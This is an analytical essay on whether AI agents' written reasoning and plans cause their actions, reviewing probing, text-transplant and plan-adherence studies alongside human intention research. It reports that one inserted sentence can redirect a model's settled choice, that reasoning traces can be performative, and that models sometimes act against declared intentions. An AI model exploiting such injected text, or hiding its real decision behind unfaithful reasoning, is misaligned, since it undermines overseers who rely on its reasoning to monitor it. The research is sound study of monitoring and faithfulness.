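Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Without reasoning, this model speaks almost every time, including on 98.9% of the occasions when it should stay silent, so any disruption of its reasoning pushes it towards speaking. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed many decisions, and replacing the missing half with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. They therefore compared the filler with real reasoning. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning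 moved decisions back towards those the model made with all of it, a modest but statistically reliable effect.

The same problem could affect an experiment on the coding agent. Deleting "write a failing test" from its plan might change what the agent does because a plan with a missing step is unusual text, regardless of what the step said. Replacing the line with another instruction of similar length would be a better test.

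Sampling several responses to the same prompt shows how often the model's behaviour is still open when it starts reasoning, so that the reasoning could still affect it. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave four reasoning models prompts that each allowed two kinds of behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request or refusing it. They drew ten responses to every prompt and called the prompt uncertain if both behaviours appeared. Between 23% and 88% of prompts were uncertain, depending on the model and the set of prompts.

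Ten responses are a fairly coarse test. If a model behaves one way 95% of the time, all ten responses will agree in about 60% of tests (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), so behavior probably still varied slightly on some prompts that looked settled. The test also counts a prompt with a nine-to-one split as uncertain, even though the model had a strong tendency from the start. Even so, for many prompts the model's behavior was not settled before the reasoning began.

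The kind of task probably explains much of the difference between these studies. The request makes clear whether a volume control can play a song, but deciding whether to interrupt a conversation takes some reasoning. Cox's tasks fit this pattern. Early probes were nearly perfect on anachronisms, where reasoning improved accuracy little overall and sometimes reduced it. They were much weaker on logic puzzles, where reasoning helped most. An AUROC above 0.9 for tool calls is therefore a poor guide to how well probes predict decisions in general.

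### Settled before it is stated

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual decisions from beginning to end. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, the same model Cox's team tried to steer. It had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. At every turn it reasoned, often at length, and then moved left, right, up or down.

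For 1,276 such decisions, the researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points, added text that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each move. They treated the choice as settled once the preferred move no longer changed. The median decision settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could also identify a sentence in which the model committed to the move. The preference had settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens.

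So the model almost always chooses a move before it writes the sentence announcing it, but usually not before it starts reasoning. Before the reasoning began, the move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four moves, and some of that difference reflected a general preference for moving right. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Only 37% of decisions settled before the reasoning first mentioned a move as a candidate, so in most cases the model was discussing moves while its preference was still changing.

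Before the model's preference settled, about 68% of the sentences described the grid, such as where the walls or the key were. Afterwards 29% did, and more of the text was about working out a solution. If the words contribute to the choice, they may do so mainly by describing the situation, well before the model writes anything that reads like a statement of intent.

Similar evidence comes from questions with a correct answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning and science. At each step of the reasoning, they used the activations to estimate how strongly the model favoured the correct answer, and counted the model as committed once this estimated probability passed 0.3. They then checked whether the text had reached the answer by that step. The activations and the text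 matched on an average of 61.9% of steps.

Li and colleagues flagged 168,302 mismatch events. In 58.0% of them, the written reasoning continued while the estimate barely moved. That percentage is a share of flagged events, not of all reasoning steps, and one step could count in several categories. When they replaced the text of such steps, accuracy was essentially unchanged. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step.

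Much of this later text therefore contributes little to the answer. But the measure tracks only the correct answer, so it is less informative when a model is going to answer incorrectly. Text that contributes little to a benchmark answer may also still matter in an agent's plan. After the coding agent has decided to write a test, the rest of its reasoning may work out which input to use and what error to expect. That reasoning wouldn't change the decision to write a test, but it could determine which test the agent writes.

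### Words can still redirect a settled choice

Okcu's team also transplanted reasoning between decisions. They paired the grid from one decision with reasoning from another that had ended in a different move, cut the reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length, and forced the model to answer. At the 90% cut, the transplanted reasoning's move ranked first in 68.9% of these mismatched cases, compared with 98.5% of control cases, where the grid and the reasoning pointed to the same move. At all three cuts, the transplanted reasoning's move had an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, and the grid's move had at most 0.165.

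The researchers could often change the model's preferred move by appending a single sentence. It said that, on checking the grid again, the correct move was the one the model currently ranked second. The results cover the 201 cases in which the model had not originally gone on to make that move. The sentence overturned the original move in every case where that move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where its probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from what the sentence said.

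A choice can settle halfway through the reasoning and still be reversed by one sentence that someone else inserts near the end, because a settled choice is only one that the model's own later text is unlikely to change. Suppose that, halfway through, the agent would go on to move up in 98% of continuations. That figure is an average over everything the model might write next, so nearly all the likely sentences must leave it high. But if the model had only one chance in ten thousand of writing "The correct move is left", that sentence could cut the probability of moving up to 10% without noticeably affecting the average.

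If a probe can decode a model's move from its activations 500 tokens before the model states it, the statement comes too late to have caused the choice. The first 700 tokens of reasoning could still have caused it, because those activations are computed from that text.

Cox's experiments on question answering show the same combination. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. Changes were more common when the researchers substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, and on the anachronisms task every model changed more than half of its answers. Cox and his co-authors describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the models had them before reasoning but gave them up when the written reasoning supported a different one.

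Transplants also have weaknesses. In Okcu's experiment the agent had to answer immediately, so it could not reason further and detect that the text described a different grid. The transplanted text also contained facts about the other grid. An agent that relied on those facts might have chosen a sensible move for the wrong grid rather than carried out a decision stated in the text. The added sentence avoids this problem because it named a move without giving new facts. But it was phrased as a correction, and a model may have learned to follow corrections regardless of their source.

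Changing the activations directly had much less effect than changing the text. Okcu and colleagues intervened on about the last twelve tokens before the forced answer, where a probe could detect fairly well how decided the model was. Steering there produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing one layer's entire internal state over those tokens with the state from a different decision redirected the move in 20.8% of cases. The activations still matter, since every effect of the text has to pass through them. One likely reason for the weak result is that all the earlier reasoning remained in the context and continued to support the original move.

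### Words the model might have written itself

Kortukov's team has evidence from text the model wrote itself, which avoids the objection that a model follows foreign text only because it is foreign. They trained probes to predict, after each sentence of a response, how likely the model was to end up behaving in a certain way. Then they had the model write several candidates for its next sentence, kept the one with the highest predicted likelihood, and repeated this until the response was complete. They did not alter the model's activations.

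Selecting sentences in this way changed what the models did. In one set of questions that offered a short-sighted choice about rewards, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning normally made that choice 46.2% of the time. This rose to 88.9% when the researchers selected sentences in favour of the choice, and fell to 5.1% when they selected against it. The shift went in the intended direction for all four models and all six behaviours, but some shifts were small. For gpt-oss-20b, selecting against wealth-seeking choices reduced them only from 7.7% to 6.3%.

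These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning merely accompanies a choice the model has already made, because selecting among the model's own sentences would then make no difference. But the procedure selects sentences throughout the response, including in the final answer, so some of the effect may come from choosing among answers rather than from the reasoning that led to them. An experiment could separate these effects by selecting sentences only during the reasoning and then letting the model answer freely.

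Words that seem unimportant to a reader may affect what a model does. In an example from Kortukov and colleagues, a model complied with a request in 70% of continuations when its response began "Okay, so I need to", and in 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". Each figure comes from only ten continuations, so the difference could easily be chance. If such differences are real, they are a problem for the idea that written plans guide actions, because the opening word would be causing the action even though it doesn't describe what to do.

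For the same reason, it would help to know whether sentences that state a plan have more influence than other sentences. Deleting a planning sentence once may underestimate its influence, because the model can write the same plan again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this problem better by resampling repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is. A fair comparison would also have to use planning sentences and other sentences from the same point in the reasoning, since Okcu's results show that the same addition has less effect once the model strongly favours a move.

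*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) comes closer to testing the plan itself, by making it conflict with the facts it was based on. Agents were given file-handling tasks in two versions, one with a certain file locked and one with it unlocked. After an agent finished reasoning, the researchers edited the line in its reasoning that gave the file's status and left the rest alone. The edit almost never changed the agent's command. Agents never moved a locked file, even when the edited line said it was unlocked. When the line was changed from unlocked to locked, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 41 pairs of tasks instead of 42, and Qwen3.5-9B still moved it in all 30.

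In one edited trace, the reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still said not to touch it and still concluded that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent acted on report.txt. It seems to have followed its written conclusion without working the answer out again from the facts above it. In the locked versions, the edit made the command to move the file more likely, but only by about a quarter as much as replacing the whole reasoning did, which was too little to change what the agents did.

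This behaviour is expected if a written plan guides the next action. It is also a little worrying, because an agent following a plan should notice when something has gone wrong, and these agents acted on plans that no longer agreed with their own notes. As *Computation, Not Memory* points out, the researchers made the edit after the plan was complete, so the experiment shows how an action depends on finished reasoning, not how the model arrived at its plan.

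### One action and a plan of many steps

Nearly all of these experiments concern a single choice that the model makes as soon as it stops reasoning, such as whether to call a tool, whether to speak, or which way to move. In Okcu's grid, the agent might well have planned a whole route to the key, but on its next turn it saw only the current grid and whether it had the key, not its earlier reasoning. Its 1,276 decisions therefore can't show whether it would have kept to a plan for more than one move.

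A future-directed intention has to last while other things happen. There is a gap of 523 tokens between settling on a move and stating it, but the agent receives nothing new during it. The coding agent's plan has to last while the agent reads the module, sees the test output and perhaps gets an unexpected error message.

This difference makes the early-choice version less plausible for later steps. When the agent writes "patch", it hasn't yet read the code, so its activations can't contain the choice of which line to change. They may contain a general tendency, such as skipping tests when a fix looks easy, and that could be enough to predict a departure from the plan. Over many steps, the written plan has more actions to influence, but by the third or fourth step the context also contains far more text that could influence them instead. A sentence that the model follows 62.5% of the time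 when it comes immediately before a forced answer might have almost no influence after forty pages of program output.

Even a weak influence could matter if it lasted. Suppose an agent chooses the right action at each of ten steps with probability 0.8 without a plan and 0.9 with one. If the steps are independent, the plan raises the chance of getting all ten right from about 11% to about 35%. Researchers who tested only one step would find a small effect and might underestimate its importance. But if the plan affected only the first step, the chance of getting all ten right would rise to only about 12%.

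Swapping the testing tool's name in the plan can distinguish these possibilities if the experimenter varies when the swap happens. In some runs, the experimenter would insert the new name immediately before the agent chooses a tool. In others, the experimenter would insert it at the start, and the agent would read files and run commands as usual before reaching that choice. The agent should be free to continue reasoning in both cases, so that it can object if it notices the change. If the agent uses the new tool only when the swap comes immediately before the choice, the written words can redirect its next action, but the plan is not guiding its later ones.

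## How often agents carry out the plans they declare

A simpler method is to let an agent write a plan, leave the plan unaltered, run the agent until it finishes or reaches a limit, and check which steps it carried out. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) did this on 2,179 tasks. Their rates show how well someone who read the plan could have predicted the agent's actions, but can't show whether the plan caused them.

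### The same agent with and without a plan

The experiment compared three conditions that used the same models and tools. With *no plan*, the agent repeatedly reasoned, acted and looked at the result. With an *unenforced plan*, the model first wrote a plan, which the software added to the agent's context before running the same loop. The agent could read the plan but didn't have to follow it. With an *enforced plan*, a program gave the agent one step at a time, so the plan determined what the agent worked on and when.

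The model also chose what kind of plan to write. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, and a sequential plan is a list that the agent may revise after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the goal into subgoals and those into smaller steps. A search plan consists of several competing plans. When the software enforces a search plan, it tries each competing plan from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best attempt.

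The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a household, with 134 tasks such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web has 1,341 tasks on websites, and WebArena contributed 204 on working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported bugs in real software projects for the agent to fix, and is the closest of the four to the coding agent with the crashing date function. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, which all have open weights and reasoned before acting. By default, the software did not return a model's earlier reasoning to its context, so the agent could usually see its plan but not the reasoning that had produced it.

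A program then compared each unenforced plan with the agent's actions. It removed text that didn't describe an action, such as an explanation, and tried to match each remaining step to something the agent had done. A plan counted as kept only if the program could match every step in the plan's order, though the agent could take extra actions in between. In one run, the plan was to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in. The agent found nothing useful on one countertop and went to another before taking the mug, then did the rest in order, so this plan counts as kept. If the agent had done everything except clean the mug, the plan would count as not kept, the same result as if the agent had ignored it.

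### Most unenforced plans lost at least one step

The table gives the percentage of unenforced plans that agents kept, averaged over three repetitions, first for all plans and then by number of steps.

| Benchmark and model | All plans | Up to 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
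| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 21.5 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web, Gemma 4 | 28.2 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
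| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena, Gemma 4 | 61.4 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

Some of these cells are based on few plans. For example, the 53.3% for DeepSeek-V4's shortest ALFWorld plans has a standard deviation of 37.7 percentage points across repetitions.

The paper's abstract gives a range for the three benchmarks other than WebArena, 22–45%, that excludes Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The figures for WebArena also differ between the text and the table. The text gives rates of 65.6–69.1% and describes WebArena as a special case because its plans averaged only 3.3 to 3.8 steps. In the table, the rates run from 42.2% to 67.9% and the plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about as long as those on the other benchmarks. If the table is right, short plans can't explain why agents carried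 out more of their plans on WebArena. Agents also did better there at almost every plan length.

Agents kept longer plans less often nearly everywhere, but longer plans also tended to be of a different kind. On ALFWorld, Gemma's sequential plans averaged 4.3 steps and it kept 49.4% of them, while its hierarchical plans averaged 10.0 steps and it kept 0.8%. The difference could come from the extra steps, the nested structure, or harder tasks that called for such plans. The criterion is a poor fit for search plans. One gave two routes for heating a tomato and throwing it away, depending on whether the tomato was in the fridge or on the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato on the countertop has no reason to carry out the other route.

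An agent can fail to complete a plan without really departing from it. Each run allowed 24 steps in the environment, so an agent could run out of steps before the end of a long plan. In the tomato example, 14 of the 20 listed actions involved the microwave, and none took the agent to the garbage can. On SWE-bench, the setup blocked agents from running tests, so an agent could not have completed one plan printed in the paper, which ends by running the full test suite. The coding agent's four-step plan, which ends with "run the test", would have had the same problem.

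The criterion is also stricter than what some agents had declared. A sequential plan allows the model to change the later steps as it learns more. If it does, the program still counts the plan as broken, because the actions no longer match the original list. Most of DeepSeek-V4's plans on ALFWorld were sequential, and it kept 30.5% of them. The plans counted as broken therefore include announced revisions, silent departures and unfinished runs.

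### How far to trust the check

To validate the program, two people independently read 100 ALFWorld runs and judged whether the agent had kept to its plan. They agreed on 71. Two people guessing at random would also agree fairly often, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two people's kappa was 0.35, which implies that they would have agreed on about 55 of the 100 runs by chance. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other.

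The program agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though neither level of agreement was very high. Oota and colleagues conclude that judging whether a free-form run preserves a plan is ambiguous, and that the program shows no sign of a systematic bias. The ambiguity seems real. If an agent plans to take one pillow to the sofa and then come back for another, but tries to pick up both at once before making two trips, reasonable people could disagree about whether it followed the plan. But the kappas can't rule out a bias, because a program that was consistently too strict would also agree poorly with both people. Comparing how many runs the program and each person accepted would be more informative. The people also read only ALFWorld runs, and the program used different matching rules on each benchmark.

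Small matching errors could greatly lower the measured rates, because one missed match makes the whole plan count as failed. Suppose the program overlooks 5% of the steps that an agent carried out. An agent that followed every plan would then appear to complete only about 60% of its ten-step plans (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Measurement error could therefore explain part of the decline with plan length. The rates show that agents often depart from unenforced plans, but they are not precise enough to establish whether the true figure for a given model is 25% or 40%.

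### Why long plans rarely survive intact

The same arithmetic applies to the agents themselves. If an agent keeps each step with probability q, independently of the others, it keeps a whole plan of n steps with probability

P(all n steps kept) = qⁿ

With q = 0.8, the formula predicts that a plan of 4.5 steps (the middle of the 4–5 range) survives about 37% of the time, and a plan of 6.5 steps about 23%. DeepSeek-V4's rates on ALFWorld were close to these, at 36.7% and 21.4%. Qwen3.6's rate was similar for the shorter plans, at 36.5%, but fell to 9.5% for the longer ones, well below the prediction.

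This calculation is only an illustration, because steps are rarely independent, nobody measured q, and the formula uses the midpoint of each range instead of the actual plan lengths. But it also fits some of the other results. DeepSeek-V4's rates on WebArena imply a q between 0.91 and 0.94 for plans of 4–5, 6–7 and 8–10 steps, and its rates on Mind2Web imply a q between 0.77 and 0.84. A roughly constant chance of losing each step would explain most of this model's decline, without assuming that it gives less weight to long plans. The results for Qwen3.6 and Gemma on ALFWorld need a further explanation, and their greater use of hierarchical plans is an obvious candidate.

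An agent with q = 0.8 carries out 80% of its planned steps but misses at least one step in most of its ten-step plans. Its plans are therefore a fairly good guide to roughly what it will do, although the agent will miss any particular step, such as the failing test, one time in five. To carry out 90% of its ten-step plans in full, it would have to carry out each step about 99% of the time.

The whole-plan rate alone can't distinguish an agent that follows 37% of its plans perfectly and ignores the rest from one that follows 37% perfectly and drops only an occasional step from the rest. Only the first agent's behaviour would suggest that, in the terms of planning theory, it had settled on some of its plans and merely written down the others.

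### What a plan did for success

The following table shows how often the agents completed their tasks. Each cell gives the percentages for DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, in that order. In the last column, the program enforced whichever kind of plan the model had chosen.

| Benchmark | No plan | Unenforced plan | Enforced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 / 53.5 / 11.2 | 48.0 / 54.0 / 15.3 | 72.1 / 66.7 / 56.0 |
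| Mind2Web | 5.8 / 4.2 / 5.1 | 3.8 / 3.6 / 4.3 | 5.1 / 3.4 / 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | 38.4 / 17.9 / 12.7 | 36.0 / 22.3 / 12.6 | 41.5 / 31.3 / 25.7 |
| WebArena | 45.5 / 33.2 / 31.8 | 47.2 / 33.8 / 30.4 | 46.0 / 40.4 / 43.2 |

Leaving a plan in the agent's context hardly changed its success rate. The rate rose in six of the twelve model-benchmark pairs and fell in the other six, never by more than 4.4 percentage points. Enforcing the plan raised the success rate over the unenforced plan in ten pairs, by up to 40.7 points for Gemma on ALFWorld, and lowered it slightly in the other two.

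The agents did about as well without the unenforced plans, which may mean the plans were only narration. The average could also hide effects that cancel out, if a plan kept an agent on course in one task but led it to search the wrong room in another. Or the agents might have had much the same course of action in mind with or without a written plan, so writing it down made no difference. To separate these possibilities, researchers could score the runs with no plan against plans that the same model wrote for the same tasks. If those runs matched the plans nearly as often as the runs with a plan did, the plans would have predicted the agents' actions without influencing them. Oota's team compared actions with plans only in runs where the agent had been given its plan.

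A judge model rated each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3, and for DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 the ratings were almost unrelated to whether the agent then completed the task. It is more likely that the judge could not tell which plans would work than that the agents ignored their plans, because the correlation was just as weak when the software enforced the plans.

The gains from enforcement are also weaker evidence about plans than they appear. The paper's most striking figure, a rise from 48% to 92% for DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, comes from making the model use search for every task, which gave it more than three attempts on average. When the model chose its own kind of plan, it reached 72%. Extra attempts don't fully explain the rise, because three runs without a plan, followed by the same kind of judging, reached only 52.6%. But search and hierarchical plans also use more model calls and generally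 more text.

"Enforced" overstates what the software did. It controlled which step the agent received next, but for predefined, hierarchical and search plans its prompts called the step or plan a "HINT" and told the agent to ignore it if the task needed something else. The researchers treated these runs as faithful to the plan's order because of how the software worked, and did not run the matching program on them. A separate measure shows how much of each enforced plan the agents finished. On ALFWorld, they completed every step of 54% to 73% of predefined plans. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 did so for only 1%, although the matching program had accepted 28–30% of the same models' *unenforced* predefined plans on that benchmark. Enforcement can hardly have made the agents that much less faithful. The two measures count different things, so apparent faithfulness can differ greatly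 depending on which is used.

So the software may have helped by giving the agent one manageable piece of the task at a time, whether or not the agent followed the plan exactly. Holding an agent to a plan can also hurt its performance. DeepSeek-V4 kept more of its plans on WebArena than anywhere else, and it succeeded in 47.2% of tasks with an unenforced plan. When the software held it to a fixed plan on every task, with no revisions, its success rate fell to 37.2%. The agent can't know in advance what live pages will contain, so some freedom to depart from the plan was presumably useful.

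Everyday coding tools often fall between these conditions. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) shows the agent its own to-do list before every turn and instructs it to mark each task completed when done. The agent can still depart from the plan, but long program output never pushes the plan out of view. Such reminders may help agents keep to their plans, since Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, found that periodic reminders reduced violations of plans that agents had been instructed to follow.

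### A decision is easier to keep than a plan

Models almost never contradict a decision when they act on it immediately. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had language models play the Stag Hunt, a game in which each of four players chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. Hunting a hare always earns a player 3 points. Hunting the stag earns each player 10 points if all four choose it, and nothing otherwise. The models wrote out their reasoning and then their choice. In 29 of 12,600 cases (0.2%), a model stated one choice in its reasoning and then made the other. In one of these, a DeepSeek model wrote that hunting the stag was safest and then chose the hare.

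At that rate, an agent would get through ten steps without a mismatch about 98% of the time. The main reason so few written plans survive therefore can't be that models are unable to do what they have just said they will do. But the models gave their reasoning and choice in a single reply, with nothing in between, and most of the six were older models, not reasoning models.

The same game shows how much easier it is to drop a commitment across two replies. Before choosing, each player broadcast one word to the others. In one round, GPT-4o noted that all the players, itself included, had said "stag" in some form. It then reasoned that somebody might defect and hunted a hare. Under the rules, the word was not binding and GPT-4o was supposed to maximise its own score, so this was not a malfunction. Its action still contradicted its declaration, but a count of mismatches within a single reply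 would not include this case.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found similarly low mismatch rates in poker. When the models had to write their decision on a labelled line, it differed from their actual move in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, the only one of the three trained specifically as a reasoning model. A cruder program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" gave mismatch rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Nearly all of these apparent mismatches came from the program, which often mistook an option the model had mentioned and rejected for its decision. This is another reason to be cautious about programs that interpret freely worded plans.

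Haiku was less reliable at following its own rules. In another test, it had to estimate its chance of winning, state the price of staying in the hand, write down the rule for folding, calling or raising, and then decide. In 218 of 1,928 decisions (11%), it gave a reasonable estimate and the right rule but announced a decision that the rule did not support. In all but one of these it was too cautious, typically calling when its rule required a raise. It then carried out the announced decision. A plan is more like such a rule than like an announced decision, because the agent has to apply it later, when another option may look attractive.

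Training in reasoning may help models act on their judgements. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether models judge that a task needs an external tool with whether they call one. For a version of Qwen3 without extended reasoning, cases in which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly exceeded cases in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly by 42.58 percentage points. For the reasoning version of the same model, the difference was 1.96 points. The two kinds of mismatch cancel out in this measure, so the reasoning version's judgements and actions may have disagreed in more than 2% of cases. The improvement is still large, but it again concerns one decision at a time.

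### The strongest models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published what share of their plans the strongest agents carry out in full. The models in Oota's study are fairly small, and stronger ones may well do better. The nearest evidence comes from *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a planner and an actor worked together on grid puzzles. The planner set one sub-goal at a time, and the actor chose the moves. In some runs the same model filled both roles. A judge model decided whether the actor had pursued each sub-goal.

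Claude Opus 5 pursued 95.8% of its sub-goals when given pictures of the puzzle and 98.3% when given a text description. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued 80.1% with pictures and 59.3% with text. If each sub-goal were an independent step in a longer plan, Opus 5 would pursue all ten steps of a ten-step plan about 65% of the time with pictures and 84% with text. That would be far better than most of the rates for unenforced plans. But the planner chose each sub-goal after seeing the current state of the puzzle, so the actor never had to follow a decision made long before. The researchers had also switched off extended reasoning, the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, and both companies have since released stronger models.

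GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that the rate at which an agent pursues its sub-goals shouldn't be treated as a measure of how well it performs. When the model received text instead of pictures, it pursued far fewer of its sub-goals, yet its success on the puzzles rose from 71.8% to 85.7%. The actor could presumably see a better move than the one the planner had asked for. The rate also counts an actor as following the plan when it pursues a sub-goal it can't achieve. In a separate test with impossible sub-goals, GPT-5.6 Sol asked for a new one only 0.4% of the time, but did so 94.5% of the time when the researchers supplied the relevant facts about the board.

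The planner and the actor often disagreed about the facts of the puzzle, even when they were the same model. When the puzzle was shown as a picture, they gave conflicting descriptions of it in 26.5% of handovers for Opus 5 and 41.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sampling accounts for some of this, since one role given the same picture twice also gives different descriptions, but the two roles disagreed with each other more than one role disagreed with itself. A plan can therefore fail even if the model hasn't changed its mind about what to do, because it reads the situation differently when it acts.

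### How often people do what they intend

People can intend to do something and still not do it, as when they break a New Year's resolution. Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap and have measured it for decades, usually by relying on people's own reports of what they intend. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* notes that intentions are often defined as instructions people give themselves, which would also be a fair description of a written plan.

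The most common measure is the correlation between how strongly people intend to do something and how much of it they do. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41. Squaring this shows that about 17% of the variation in behaviour goes along with variation in intention, a little below the 20–40% that *The Best Laid Plans* gives for behaviour in general.

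*Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a vaccination study from Hong Kong, cites an estimate by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran that about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so. It also cites a review of 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then observed what they did, which is closer to editing an agent's plan. A medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, where 0.2 of a standard deviation counts as small and 0.5 as medium. So intentions influence what people do, but less than the correlations might suggest.

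One way to narrow the gap is to plan in more detail. An *implementation intention* ties an action to a cue: "if X happens, then I will do Y". Someone who intends to exercise more might decide, "If it is Monday and I have finished work, I will go straight to the pool." *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reviews research on this technique. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, planning when and how to exercise, planning for obstacles, and keeping track of one's own behaviour partly accounted for the link between intending to exercise and exercising.

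Agents' plans are mostly lists of steps without cues. The coding agent's plan puts the failing test before the patch, but it doesn't include a rule such as "if I see an obvious fix while reading the module, I will write the test first anyway". That rule would cover the moment when the agent is most likely to skip the test. The rules that Haiku wrote in the poker experiment had this if–then form, but it still broke them in 11% of decisions. An additional instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors roughly in half.

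Comparing the 12–68% of plans that agents keep with the 53% of people who act on an intention would be misleading. The human figure usually concerns one kind of action, while the agents had to complete every step of a plan in order. If each of five independent intentions had a 53% chance of success, a person would carry out all five only about 4% of the time. But people may have to remember an intention for weeks and act on it despite tiredness, temptation or bad weather, while the agents had minutes of work to do and could reread the plan throughout. A better human comparison would be someone following an open recipe, who would probably complete far more than half of the steps.

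A correlation between intention and action depends on the difference in behavior between people who intend to act and people who don't, whereas a success rate describes only those who intend to. Suppose half of a group intends to exercise and half of the group ends up exercising. A correlation of 0.41 then means that about 70% of those with the intention exercise, compared with about 30% of those without it. *Beyond the cross‐section* explains that health psychologists define the gap between intention and action in two main ways, by explained variance and by how well people turn intentions into action. Oota's whole-plan rates resemble a success rate, but they include no runs without the plan, so they have no counterpart to the 30%.

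The human research undermines one argument for the narration view. If failing to follow through half the time showed that there was no intention, most people would have very few intentions. A lapsed intention differs from an idle remark because the agent is answerable for not following through, and a count of completed steps doesn't measure that.

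## Whether departures are reasoned revisions or lapses

Whole-plan rates like those of Oota and colleagues do not distinguish a sensible change of plan from a forgotten step, so to apply the test of stability, researchers have to find out why the agent departed from its plan.

### When to reopen a settled question

In his 1992 paper, Bratman sorts new information by its effect on an earlier intention. Some information requires a person to reconsider, chiefly the discovery that they can't do what they intended. Other information, such as a further advantage of the option they chose, gives them no reason to. Bratman calls the cases in between prima facie triggers. For example, someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert might arrive to find that the tickets cost more than expected, or hear on the way about a string quartet concert. They can still go to the theatre, but the case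 for it is weaker.

Reconsidering a plan after a trigger is worthwhile only if the person would change their mind and gain enough from the change to justify the effort of thinking again. So a person who planned to go to the theatre can reasonably go, even if they would reasonably have chosen the quartet had they stopped to think.

People rarely calculate whether reconsidering would be worthwhile, since the calculation is itself a form of deliberation. They rely on habits, and Bratman judges these habits by their long-run results. Suppose a coding agent meets 100 minor surprises, loses 1 point each time it reconsiders, and could gain 10 points by changing its plan in each of five cases. An agent that always reconsiders loses 100 points and gains 50. One that reconsiders 15 times, including four of the five cases that matter, loses 15 and gains 40. The second agent misses one good opportunity,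 but Bratman would still call its persistence on that occasion reasonable.

He makes an exception when the agent can plainly see that changing its plan would be worth the trouble, because refusing would then be a kind of habit worship. But he conjectures that the designer of an artificial planner could ignore this exception and install whichever habits work best overall.

Training might similarly give a reasoning model good habits about when to persist with a step and when to drop it, if rewards for finished tasks favour such habits. The model may then drop a step at a sensible moment without writing down a reason, so a departure with no stated reason is not necessarily a lapse.

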